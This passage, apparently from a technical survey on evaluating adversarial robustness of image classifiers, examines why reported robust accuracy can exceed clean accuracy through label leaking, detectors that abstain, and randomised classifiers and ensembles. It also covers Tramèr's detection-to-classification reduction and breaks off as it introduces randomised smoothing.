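These excesses come from images that CLIP labels correctly, since the protocol never alters the others. With AOM's correction, CLIP mislabels many of these images when they are clean but labels them correctly when they are attacked. Malik and colleagues count every such image as a genuine restoration, because their definition of label leaking covers only images that undefended CLIP mislabeled before the attack. The original definition by Kurakin and colleagues is broader. It compares attacks that use the true label with attacks that don't, regardless of how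 the clean image was classified.

ATAC's results on CIFAR-100 indicate how much the narrower definition can miss. ATAC scored 86.27% under ordinary PGD. Undefended CLIP misclassifies 42.86% of the clean images, so even if ATAC classified all of those correctly under attack, at least 43.4% of the test set must be images that CLIP labelled correctly and ATAC restored. Under the targeted attack, ATAC scored only 18.02%. At least 25 points of its original score therefore came from images that would count as genuine successes under the corrected protocol, but that ATAC misclassifies when the attack stops using the true label.

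Su and Balogh's AutoAttack results are similar. Much like the corrected protocol, AutoAttack does not alter images that the attacked model already misclassifies. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, ATAC scored 85.18% under AutoAttack, four points above its own clean accuracy of 81.04% and almost equal to undefended CLIP's clean accuracy of 85.08%. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy when AutoAttack runs on the defended classifier itself, so the alterations must have been computed against undefended CLIP. Across the six datasets they tested, ATAC averaged 60.23% under AutoAttack and 81.36% under PGD. Much of that difference is probably because AutoAttack left the images CLIP misclassified unaltered, though its targeted attacks may also have contributed.

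### Caps on the published results

Malik and colleagues give another valid test, which is that a defence "cannot become more accurate as the attack grows stronger". ReACT-CLIP fails this test in their main results, where its average accuracy over 12 datasets under ten steps of PGD rises from 58.47% at 1/255 to 61.04% at 4/255.

The ReACT-CLIP paper explains that weak attacks are harder to tell apart from clean inputs, so the defence leaves some of them uncorrected. The reported detection rates support this, since the defence detects 93.24% of attacked images at 1/255 and 99.76% at 4/255. But an attacker with a budget of 4/255 can also make a change of 1/255 and escape detection more often. ReACT-CLIP's robust accuracy is therefore at most 58.47% at 4/255 and at every larger budget. Taking the lowest result for each dataset separately lowers this bound to about 57.7% at 16/255, where the paper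 reports 59.83%.

Several rival defences show the same pattern. The next table gives Malik and colleagues' averages over nine datasets under 100 steps of PGD. For each defence, the last column applies the bound by taking the lowest of its clean accuracy and its results at 1/255 and 4/255 under PGD, AutoAttack and the Carlini–Wagner attack (a gradient attack with a different loss).

| Defence | Own clean accuracy | PGD at 1/255 | PGD at 4/255 | Cap on robust accuracy at 4/255 |
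|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 65.23% | 27.94% | 48.64% | 23.28% |
| Defend-CLIP | 62.34% | 44.72% | 58.02% | 44.72% |
| AOM | 51.86% | 57.60% | 61.07% | 51.86% |
| ReACT-CLIP | 64.59% | 58.99% | 63.67% | 56.40% |

The largest correction is to MAC, a counterattack defence that works on several distorted views of the picture and adjusts its response to the apparent severity of the attack. Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, report 90.9% clean accuracy on Caltech101, 82.0% under a weak attack (one step at 1/255) and 80.6% under a strong one (100 steps at 4/255). Those two attacks differ in both the number of steps and the budget. Malik and colleagues ran 100 steps at both budgets on the same dataset, and MAC did much worse at the smaller one, scoring 50.94% at 1/255 and 76.37% at 4/255.

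Longer attacks can also raise these defences' accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, ReACT-CLIP scores 77.67% after ten steps of PGD and 83.00% after 100. PGD with more steps is a stronger attack on undefended CLIP, but it also seems to give the correction a clearer direction to reverse.

The caps barely lower ReACT-CLIP's measured robust accuracy, which stays above 56%. Averages of this kind can't tighten the caps any further. Paired results for each image might, but measuring the defence's actual robustness requires an attack that takes the defence into account.

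### Attacks that do not know about the defence

Malik and colleagues ran only oblivious attacks, so none of the four uses a gradient that passes through the correction. They point out that many attackers will have the public CLIP model without knowing what a particular user has added to it. Using oblivious attacks also makes their results comparable with published results for AOM, Defend-CLIP, TTC, DOC and MAC.

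These are fair reasons to include an oblivious attack, but they don't justify calling the result robust accuracy. A defence is also hard to keep secret when its code is public, as ReACT-CLIP's is. Even an attacker who knows nothing about the defence can benefit by choosing a targeted attack or a smaller change.

*Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) edits one layer of CLIP so that it responds strongly to the average shift that attacks cause, then corrects the inputs that trigger the response. The probe detects an attack without identifying a particular class, so it need not leak labels the way ATAC does. It still depends on attacks producing a familiar shift, which an attacker who knows about the probe has reason to avoid.

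An adaptive attack on ReACT-CLIP could follow the same plan as Lure. The attacker would replace the on-off decision with a smooth curve, average the gradient over many draws of the noise, and search for pictures that remain wrong after correction. Lure reduced ATAC's accuracy from 66–91% to 3–16%, but ReACT-CLIP uses a different correction and might keep more of its accuracy. Its average robust accuracy at 4/255 on the nine datasets could be anywhere from 0% to 56.40%, because it has no certificate and no one has tested it with an adaptive attack.

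## Classifiers that may refuse to answer

The CLIP defences in the previous section repair a suspicious input and then label it, whereas a detector refuses to label it. Papers on detectors often report higher accuracy under attack than on clean images, even when the attack works properly and leaks no labels, because they count a refusal as an error on a clean image but as a success on an altered one.

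*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes a classifier that may refuse to answer as a predictor, which chooses a label, and a rejector, which computes a score that determines whether the classifier gives that label or refuses. A simple rejector refuses whenever the network's highest class probability falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold generally reduces wrong answers but increases refusals. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes refusing because a mistake is likely on an input from refusing because the input is very unlike the training data.

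*MagNet* (2017) presented an early detector that flags unfamiliar inputs. It passes each image through an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild ordinary images, and refuses to answer if the rebuilt image differs too much from the original. On CIFAR-10 it scored 86.8% on clean images, 96.0% under an iterative attack with a budget of 0.01, and 99.9% with a budget of 0.025. Accuracy rose with the budget because larger alterations are easier to detect. These attacks targeted the undefended network, and later that year *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) reported that the defence fails.

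### Why refusals break the bound

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) still uses MagNet's scoring rule, for a detector that looks for abrupt changes between a network's layers. They tested it on CIFAR-10 using PGD at 8/255, with attacks computed against only the network, not the detector, and varied how readily the detector refuses.

| Clean images refused | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
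|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88.70% | 99.27% |
| 10% | 84.73% | 99.68% |
| 25% | 71.71% | 99.92% |
| 50% | 48.70% | 99.95% |

Without the detector, PGD reduces this network's accuracy to 0%. Every success in the last column is therefore a refusal, and the system gives no correct labels under attack. Yun and colleagues also combine the two accuracies into an overall accuracy, weighted by the probability that an input is adversarial. At the 50% setting, overall accuracy is 48.70% when no inputs are adversarial and 99.95% when all of them are.

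Counting a refusal as a success under attack but an error on clean images has a sensible aim. *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (2019) considers a server that should give honest users the true label and stop attackers from causing a wrong one. Refusing to answer an attacker achieves the second goal. But under this scoring, a classifier that refuses every input gets 0% on clean images and 100% under every attack.

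The proof that robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy assumes that both count the same answers as successes. Under MagNet's rule, a refusal counts as a success only on altered images, so an image whose clean version is refused can count towards robust accuracy but not clean accuracy. The bound is guaranteed only if an answer gets the same score whether or not the input was altered.

### Three ways to score the same classifier

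In this invented example, a classifier labels 100 images. The last column gives the worst answer an attacker can obtain within the budget, counting a wrong label as worse than a refusal.

| Number of images | Answer on the original | Worst answer under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | right | right |
| 20 | right | refusal |
| 10 | right | wrong |
| 15 | refusal | refusal |
| 5 | wrong | wrong |

| Scoring rule | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Bound guaranteed? |
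|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal is an error on originals and a success on altered images | 80% | 85% | No |
| A refusal is always an error | 80% | 50% | Yes |
| The original must get the right label, and no altered version may get a wrong one | 80% | 70% | Yes |

The rule in the last row comes from *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022), which calls the resulting score "robust accuracy with detection". The rule still allows refusals only on altered images, but it also requires a correct answer on the original, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. A classifier that always refuses therefore scores 0%.

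The bound also holds if refusals count as successes in both clean and robust accuracy, which would be 95% and 85% here. However, a classifier that always refuses would then score 100% on both. The bound only rules out an inconsistent comparison, so readers also need to know how often the classifier answers. *Learning to Verify* (2026) measures performance jointly by the quality of the answers and the share of inputs answered. *Robust Privacy* (2026) makes the model answer every time in its tests of privacy attacks, so that an attack cannot fail only because the model refused.

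Readers can often convert published figures to Tramèr's rule. At the 5% setting, Yun and colleagues' detector fails on 11.30% of clean images and 0.73% of attacked ones. It therefore succeeds on both versions of between 87.97% and 88.70% of images, depending on how much the failures overlap. Counted this way, robust accuracy no longer exceeds clean accuracy, but the result covers only one attack, which ignored the detector.

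### Answers that contain several labels

Some classifiers return a set of labels, such as {cat, dog}. Conformal prediction, for example, produces sets that contain the true label with a specified frequency. A set of every possible label gives the user no more information than a refusal.

Robust accuracy also cannot exceed clean accuracy for a classifier that returns a set of labels, if an answer counts as correct whenever the set contains the true label, for both clean and altered images. The bound can fail if a clean image counts as correct only when the classifier returns the true label alone, while an altered image needs only a set containing it. A classifier that always returns all ten CIFAR-10 labels would then score 0% clean and 100% robust. Under the consistent rule it scores 100% on both even though its answers are uninformative, so a paper should also report the average set size.

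### Turning a detector into a classifier

Even with consistent scoring, a detector's robust accuracy is hard to judge, because refusing seems easier than finding the right label. Tramèr proves that this advantage is limited, since any detector that is robust at budget ε can be turned into an ordinary classifier, with no option to refuse, that is at least as robust at ε/2.

The new classifier handles an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, as follows.

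1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it refuses, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts.
3. If the search finds such an input, return the detector's label for it. Otherwise, return a random label.

Suppose the detector is robust on an image x with true label y. Then it labels x as y, and for every other input within ε of x, it either outputs y or refuses to answer. The attacker submits some x̂ within ε/2 of x.

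If the detector accepts x̂, its label must be y, because x̂ is well within ε of x. If it refuses, the search in step 2 is certain to succeed, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different input x′, but by the triangle inequality

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector accepts x′, and x′ is within ε of x, so the detector must label it y. The new classifier is therefore correct on every image where the detector is robust. Its clean accuracy is also at least as high as the detector's, because it uses the detector's label whenever the detector accepts an image.

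For example, a detector labels a picture "day" if its brightness is above 0.56 and "night" if it is below 0.44, and refuses in between. A daytime picture has a brightness of 0.58. A change of up to 0.12 can lower this to 0.46, which makes the detector refuse but can't make it answer "night". An attacker limited to half that change, 0.06, lowers the brightness to 0.52, and the detector refuses. The search then covers brightnesses from 0.46 to 0.58, where the detector labels every picture it accepts "day".

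Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a code can detect a certain number of errors in a message, it can correct half as many by choosing the nearest valid message.

The search makes the classifier impractical. For a neural network, finding an accepted input among all those within ε/2 is a non-convex optimisation problem with no known efficient solution in general. A gradient search might miss the accepted input, and then the proof no longer applies. But the construction needs no extra training data, because it uses the trained detector unchanged.

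The reverse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector can refuse any input that has a differently labelled input within ε/2. Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε to x̂, and the detector accepts x̂. Then x̂ has the same label as the point halfway between x and x̂, which the classifier labels correctly because it is robust around x. So the detector either refuses x̂ or labels it correctly. The detector also refuses clean images near a decision boundary, which lowers its clean accuracy to the original classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2.

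### What published detectors would imply

Tramèr's reduction lets readers compare a detector with ordinary robust classifiers, which researchers have tested much more thoroughly. If a detector has 90% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255, then there is a slow classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255.

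Tramèr applied this comparison to 14 published detectors. Many papers gave only error rates, so Tramèr estimated robust accuracy with detection by assuming that the different errors never fall on the same image:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 100% − clean error − false alarms − missed attacks

For a detector by Raghuram and colleagues, with 5% clean error, 20% false alarms and 19% missed attacks, this gives 56%. If these errors overlapped, the implied claim would be even stronger. The next table lists six of the 14 detectors by their developers' surnames.

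| Detector | Dataset | Budget ε | Claimed, with detection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 (ℓ2) | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 (ℓ2) | 56% | 10% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 (ℓ∞) | 81% | 59% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 10/255 (ℓ∞) | 76% | 30% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (ℓ∞) | 66% | 79% |
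| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet | 2/255 (ℓ∞) | 30% | 55% |

Twelve of the 14 claims, all except those for the detectors by Roth and by Jha, implied a classifier more robust than any then known. None of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough, and stronger attacks later broke several of the defences. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the evaluations used fixed attacks not adapted to the detector.

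Proven results, by contrast, fit the reduction. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier had 39% certified accuracy at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255, while a certified detector had 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. In both comparisons, the detector covers twice the alteration size at nearly the same accuracy.

The same check can be applied to Yun and colleagues' 2025 detector. If its robust accuracy of 87.97% at 8/255 were a worst-case result, it would imply a classifier with at least that accuracy at 4/255, nine points above Tramèr's reference figure. But Yun and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, which lowers the detector's score while pushing the network towards a wrong label. With the detector set to refuse 5% of clean images, this attack reduced robust accuracy to between 20.72% and 23.39%, depending on how much weight it gave to evading the detector. Those figures cover only the 92.49% of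 images that the network labelled correctly before the attack, so robust accuracy with detection over the whole test set is at most about 19%.

The same detector did much better on top of an adversarially trained network, keeping at least 93.32% of the initially correct images under the adaptive attack. If that network's clean accuracy were 85%, at least 74% of all images would pass Tramèr's rule, after subtracting 5 points for clean refusals. The implied classifier would be no more robust at 4/255 than known ones, so the reduction would give no reason to doubt the result. However, a better attack could lower the 93.32% figure.

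### Limits of the reduction

A detector that fails this check may still work. Its developers may have made a real breakthrough, or slow classifiers may be capable of robustness that fast ones cannot reach. Tramèr doubts the second explanation because the evidence suggests that a lack of training data limits robustness more than a lack of computation. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but far less on new ones. This argument is about current methods and is not part of the proof.

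The argument is weaker for certified detectors, because unlimited computation can clearly improve certification. Given enough time, a program could certify any robust image by checking every allowed alteration. The proof also needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and the usual measure of a patch attack, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not obey it.

Detectors can still be useful despite the reduction. It equates detection at ε with classification at ε/2, so a detector may protect many images at ε that no known classifier can label correctly there. A detector may also be much faster than the equivalent construction. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) says Tramèr's construction takes too much computation to deploy and offers a guarantee that takes less. The guarantee uses a Lipschitz constant,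 a limit on how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. An alteration within the budget can push an image only a limited way past the decision boundary, so a successful attack leaves the network with a small margin between its top two labels. A detector can refuse every input with a margin that small. A useful constant is hard to find because computed limits for standard networks are far too loose, and with a very loose limit the detector would have to refuse nearly all clean images too.

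### When a refusal should count against the defence

Tramèr's rule accepts a refusal after any alteration, however small. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) argue for accepting refusals on the grounds that it makes little sense to demand a confident label everywhere near an image. In their simplest example, two inputs exactly ε apart have different labels. Adversarial training requires both labels at the same points, so the trained classifier must get one of the inputs wrong. A classifier whose confidence falls with distance from each input can get both right and refuse in between.

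Their method, CCAT, trains a network to do this. For an image altered by δ, the training target mixes the true label with equal probabilities for all labels, and the weight on the true label is

λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞ / ε))^ρ

With ρ = 10, the value Stutz and colleagues used, λ is 1 for the original image, about 0.001 at half the budget and 0 at the full budget. At test time the classifier refuses any input on which its confidence is below a threshold. They set the threshold so that the classifier refuses at most 1% of the clean images it would label correctly.

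CCAT's main advantage is against attacks it wasn't trained on. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, its robust error was 39.1% at the ℓ∞ budget used in training, compared with 56.0% for an adversarially trained network that could also refuse. Under an ℓ2 attack, which neither was trained on, the errors were 29.0% for CCAT and 99.4% for the other network. On CIFAR-10, CCAT's error was slightly higher at the training budget (68.4% against 62.7%) but much lower under the ℓ2 attack (52.2% against 98.4%).

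These percentages leave out images on which the attacker can get only refusals. Robust accuracy can therefore exceed clean accuracy, because the two figures may cover different images. Suppose a classifier answers on 80 of 100 clean images and gets 72 right, for 90% clean accuracy. If the attacker can make it answer on the other 20, all correctly, and no attack causes new errors, robust accuracy is 92%. CCAT's strict limit on clean refusals keeps this effect small, but a paper whose classifier refuses more often could report a misleading result.

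Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) argue for penalising some refusals in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*. If a self-driving car's classifier refuses to read a slightly altered speed limit sign, a person may have to take over. They found that CCAT refuses only 1.82% of clean MNIST digits and has 75.50% robust accuracy with detection at a budget of 0.4. But for 99.30% of the digits, some alteration of 0.02 or less makes it refuse. CCAT's training encourages this, because with a training budget of 0.3, the formula above sets the target confidence in the true label at only about 55% after a change of 0.02.

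An attacker may even want refusals. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes an attack on text classifiers that leaves the classifier accurate but makes its detector unreliable. The proposed remedy also uses the classifier's confidence, which ordinary attacks tend to lower but this one does not. On one dataset, the remedy raised a detector's average accuracy on the attacked texts from 34.9% to 82.6%, though it also weakened detection of an ordinary attack.

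Chen and colleagues replace the single score with a curve. For each α between 0 and 1, an image counts as robust if the classifier labels it correctly under every alteration up to αε, and either labels it correctly or refuses to answer under every larger alteration up to ε. At α = 0 this is Tramèr's rule, and at α = 1 every refusal within the budget counts as an error. In the 100-image example, the curve would start at 70% and fall to 50%. No point on the curve can exceed clean accuracy, because the classifier must always label the original image correctly.

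The curve also gives the average loss when the penalty for a refusal depends on the size of the alteration. If the penalty falls linearly from 1 at no alteration to 0 at ε, the total loss is the average robust error along the curve. In the example, if the error rose in a straight line from 30% to 50%, the loss would be 40%.

The price of penalising refusals appears in a theorem that Chen and colleagues prove for two labels. Their construction starts from an ordinary classifier and refuses any input within δε of its decision boundary. The resulting error at α is no higher than the original classifier's robust error at budget

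ε′ = max((α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε)

The best choice of δ is (1 − α)/2, which gives ε′ = (1 + α)ε/2. When α = 0, this is Tramèr's ε/2. When α = 1/2, refusals count as errors up to half the budget, and the original classifier has to be robust at 3ε/4. When α = 1, ε′ equals ε, so the option to refuse has no guaranteed benefit.

Chen and colleagues built a practical version, CPR, which runs a short PGD attack on each input and refuses to answer if the attack changes the label. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under attacks designed for each defence, CPR on a TRADES network had 57.1% robust accuracy with detection, compared with 50.0% for a TRADES network that refused on low confidence. When every refusal counted as an error, CPR's robust accuracy was at most 45.9%.

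In the same test, CCAT had 27.7% robust accuracy with detection, but 0% when refusing an input changed by up to 5% of the budget counted as an error. On CIFAR-10, 5% of the budget is only 0.4/255, which is less than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, so an attacker who has to submit such a file could not make that change. The MNIST result is more relevant in practice because 0.02 is about five of those steps.

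## Classifiers that randomise, vote or adapt to their inputs

A randomised classifier may label the same picture correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. The definition of robust accuracy used so far depends on whether each picture is classified correctly or not, so it needs restating in terms of probabilities.

### Expected accuracy

For a test image x with true label y, let p(x′) be the probability, over the classifier's random draw, that it labels an image x′ as y.

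- Expected clean accuracy is the average of p(x) over the test images.
- Expected robust accuracy is the average of the lowest p(x′) that the attacker can reach with any x′ in S(x).

Since S(x) contains x, the lowest p(x′) over S(x) is at most p(x) for every image. Averaging preserves this inequality, so expected robust accuracy cannot exceed expected clean accuracy. If every probability is 0 or 1, the definitions and the proof reduce to the earlier ones. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) gives the same definitions in terms of error rather than accuracy, with clean error as the special case where the attacker can make no change.

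Papers estimate these averages from a limited number of runs, and two runs can differ by chance. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time on each of 1,000 images, and the attack has no effect. The difference in accuracy between the clean and attacked runs has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, and measured accuracy under attack exceeds measured clean accuracy nearly half the time.

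Worst-case scoring, by contrast, understates robust accuracy. If an image counts only when the classifier is right on both runs, the score in this example drops to 81%, although the attack changed nothing. For each image, the evaluator should run a randomised classifier many times on both the original and the altered version, then take the lower of the two success rates.

### What the attacker knows about the draw

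These definitions assume that the attacker chooses the alteration before the classifier makes its draw. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, give the attacker full knowledge of the classifier, including its preprocessing, but no knowledge of the draw and no control over it. An attacker who does know the draw, perhaps because the software uses a predictable seed, faces an ordinary deterministic classifier and can tailor the alteration to it. Hence:

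robust accuracy, draw known ≤ robust accuracy, draw unknown ≤ expected clean accuracy

The difference can be large. Suppose the top left pixel of every picture has the value 100 and the attacker may change it by up to 8. Model A labels every picture correctly unless that pixel is above 104, and Model B does so unless it is below 96. Each model has 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, but no pixel value fools both.

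A defender who tosses a fair coin for each picture to choose between A and B still has 100% clean accuracy. The attacker can set the pixel to 108 or 92, and either choice fools the classifier half the time, so robust accuracy is 50%. This is far above the robust accuracy of either model alone, but well below the mixture's clean accuracy. If the coin is biased to pick A 70% of the time, the attacker targets A and robust accuracy falls to 30%. If the attacker can see how the coin lands, robust accuracy is 0%.

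The 50% also assumes a single attempt. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who submits the same picture N times and needs only one wrong answer. If the classifier makes a fresh random draw each time and is right with probability p, it is right all N times with probability pᴺ. The coin's 50% falls to 0.1% over ten attempts, and even a classifier that is right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of being right on all 100 attempts. The bound still holds if clean accuracy also requires N correct answers on the unaltered picture. Comparing N attempts under attack with one clean attempt exaggerates the damage done by the alteration.

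Lucas and colleagues recommend keeping the random draw fixed so that an attacker gains nothing from repeated attempts. But an attacker with full access then knows the draw.

### When randomising helps

For each image, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues compare the probability of drawing a model that the attacker could fool individually with the largest probability of drawing a model that one alteration fools. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after the game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Averaged over images, it gives an exact formula:

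robust error of the mixture = average robust error of its members − average matching penny gap

In the pixel example, the attacker can fool either model, but any one alteration fools only half of the mixture. The gap is therefore 50 points, and the robust error is 100% − 50% = 50%. If one alteration fools every vulnerable model, the gap is zero and the mixture is no more robust than its best member.

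For two models, Dbouk and Shanbhag work out when the mixture wins. Let P be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either model but not both at once. Randomising helps only if P exceeds the difference between the models' robust accuracies. The best mixture is then always a fair coin, with

robust error = ½ (error of A + error of B − P)

If A is robust on 50% of images, B on 40%, and P is 20%, choosing between them by coin flip gives a robust accuracy of 55%. If P is 5%, the robust accuracy falls to 47.5%, and the defender does better using A alone.

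Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that, for any deterministic classifier with two labels, some mixture of classifiers does better in the worst case. However, their proof assumes that the attacker is penalised for either the number of inputs altered or the size of the changes, whereas the usual threat model has no such penalty.

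They also built a mixture of two networks. They adversarially trained one network, generated adversarial examples against it, and trained a helper network on those examples. At test time, the mixture used the robust network with probability 80% and the helper with probability 20%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they reported that the mixture had 55% accuracy under PGD and 80% clean accuracy, compared with 42% and 83% for the robust network alone.

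The 55% satisfies the clean-accuracy bound but fails a tighter one. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that the helper network in this method has no robust accuracy of its own. On the 42% of images, at most, where the robust network holds, the attacker can therefore fool the helper, which leaves an accuracy of at most 80%. On the other 58%, the attacker can fool the robust network, which leaves at most 20%. The mixture's robust accuracy is then at most

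0.42 × 80% + 0.58 × 20% = 45.2%

so the attack must have missed something. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, had already found what it was. The attack had followed the gradient of the average loss over both networks, which is the usual advice for randomised defences. For two linear classifiers, this can produce an alteration that points between the two decision boundaries and crosses neither, even when a change of the same size aimed at one of them would have succeeded.

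Their own attack, ARC, attacks the networks one at a time, starting with the most probable, and keeps a change only if it does not raise the mixture's expected accuracy. They retrained the defence with a small network, ResNet-20, and chose the mixing probability that looked best under PGD, which selected the robust network about 90% of the time.

| Classifier and attack, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Accuracy under attack |
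|---|---|
| Robust network alone, PGD | 45.66% |
| Mixture, PGD on the average loss | 61.10% |
| Mixture, the same with ten random restarts | 62.95% |
| Mixture, ARC | 40.71% |

Restarts normally make an attack stronger, but here they made it slightly weaker, because the alteration with the highest average loss is not always the one that fools the most networks. Nine tenths of 45.66% is 41.1%, close to the ARC result, so the helper network added practically no robust accuracy in the tenth of the time it was in use. The mixture did worse than the robust network alone on all five network designs that Dbouk and Shanbhag tried, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets.

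They found a less extreme case with three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each network resisted about 87% of the alterations computed against the others but none of those computed against itself. If no alteration could fool two of them, choosing one at random would give a robust accuracy of 66.7%. The measured robust accuracy was 43.36% under PGD on the average loss and 14.88% under ARC. Most images therefore clearly have alterations that fool several networks at once, even though alterations computed against one network rarely fool the others.

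### Telling randomness from a weak attack

In an earlier defence, Xie and colleagues resized each image at random and padded it with zeros in a random position, giving about 12,500 possible results. They tested attacks on a small, fixed set of these and reported that the strongest reduced accuracy to 32.8% on images that had been labelled correctly before the attack. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as computationally impossible. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) bypassed the defence by optimising each alteration over the whole distribution of resizings and paddings, a method called expectation over transformation.

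Fixing the random draw is another useful test, because ordinary attacks work better on a deterministic classifier. Lucas and colleagues did this with DiffPure, a defence that adds random noise to a picture and then uses an image generator to remove it. Accuracy under AutoAttack's version of PGD was 88% with fresh noise each time and 67% with the same noise every time. It was 83% when the defence alternated between two noise patterns, and with three patterns it matched the accuracy with fresh noise.

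They conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the noise removal, which is deterministic. The remaining 21 points may arise because the random draw protects some images, as the coin did, or only because it confuses the attack's gradients. Two or three alternating patterns restore nearly all the lost accuracy, so a better attack that handles a few patterns jointly could test which explanation is right with little computation.

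### Two labels, and more than two

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that for every randomised two-label classifier, there is a deterministic one at least as robust. The deterministic classifier answers "yes" whenever the randomised classifier's probability of "yes" exceeds some threshold. So a defender who can use any decision rule never needs randomness when there are two labels.

In the pixel example, suppose the labels are "yes" and "no". The attacker can make A and B disagree but can't make both wrong. A rule that answers "yes" whenever they disagree is robust only on the "yes" pictures, and one that answers "no" is robust only on the "no" pictures. Their robust accuracies add up to 100%, so the better rule reaches at least 50%, matching the coin flip. A defender who understands the models' flaw can reach 100% robust accuracy by using A when the pixel is at most 100 and B otherwise.

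*A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Pal and Vidal, 2020) reaches a similar result in a narrower setting. The attacker and defender each add a small change to a picture that lies close to a straight decision boundary between two classes. Both a random defence and a deterministic one are optimal in this game.

With more than two labels, a randomised classifier can outperform every deterministic one. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five points, each with its own label, at the corners of a regular pentagon with sides of 1.5ε. The attacker can move each point by up to ε, which is enough to bring two neighbouring points to the same position, but not two points that are further apart.

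Where two neighbouring corners' areas overlap, a deterministic rule gives each point only one label, so it cannot be robust on both corners. At most two of the five corners can be chosen without including neighbours, which limits robust accuracy to 40%. A randomised rule can choose between the two neighbours' labels with equal probability wherever their areas overlap. Each corner then gets its true label at least half the time, for a robust accuracy of 50%. Both rules can have 100% clean accuracy, because each corner lies outside its neighbours' areas.

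Randomising also helps with three points if any two can be perturbed to a common input but all three cannot. The limit on robust accuracy is then 33.3% without randomness and 50% with it. For a ring of four points, the limit is 50% either way, so a ring of conflicts doesn't guarantee a benefit. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that randomising can help only when some structure of this kind is present, and they construct distributions where its advantage approaches 50 percentage points. Nobody has shown that photographs contain these patterns often enough to matter.

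### Voting

An ensemble can also run all its members and return the majority answer. This vote is deterministic, and the original bound applies to it, so its robust accuracy cannot exceed its own clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy can still exceed the clean accuracy of an individual member.

Suppose three models label images as follows, and no allowed alteration changes any of their answers.

| Images | Model A | Model B | Model C | Majority vote |
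|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | wrong | right | right | right |
| Second third | right | wrong | right | right |
| Last third | right | right | wrong | right |

Each model has 66.7% clean accuracy, while the vote has 100% clean accuracy and 100% robust accuracy. The bound therefore holds for the vote, with the two accuracies equal. A paper that compared the vote's robust accuracy with a single model's clean accuracy would seem to break the bound by 33 points, even if the attack had no mistakes.

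A majority vote can be robust even if none of its members is. If three models each have 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, but no alteration fools two of them at once, the vote is always right. Choosing one of the three at random would give a robust accuracy of only 66.7%. Voting can also lower accuracy. If two of the three models are wrong on every image, with the errors shared equally, each model is right on a third of the images and the vote is right on none.

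The members' clean accuracies impose a looser limit. If the vote needs two of three members to be right, its clean accuracy is at most 1.5 times their average, and its robust accuracy cannot exceed that limit either. Three members that average 50% could therefore give a robust accuracy of up to 75%. Once the average reaches 66.7%, the limit is 100%, which excludes no possible value. This is why the missing clean accuracy of the Omni vote, discussed earlier, cannot be recovered from the accuracy of other networks in its pool.

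By the threshold theorem, for any random choice among a set of two-label classifiers, some weighted vote among the same classifiers is at least as robust. If each classifier is equally likely to be chosen, this vote returns "yes" when at least k of them do, for a suitable k. Random choice needs less computation, though, because it runs only one network per picture. Dbouk and Shanbhag estimate that one leading deterministic ensemble needs about four times as much computation as a single network, and they developed a training method for randomised ensembles to reach similar robustness with less computation.

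### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing takes a vote over noisy copies of one picture. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier f and add Gaussian noise η of standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often:

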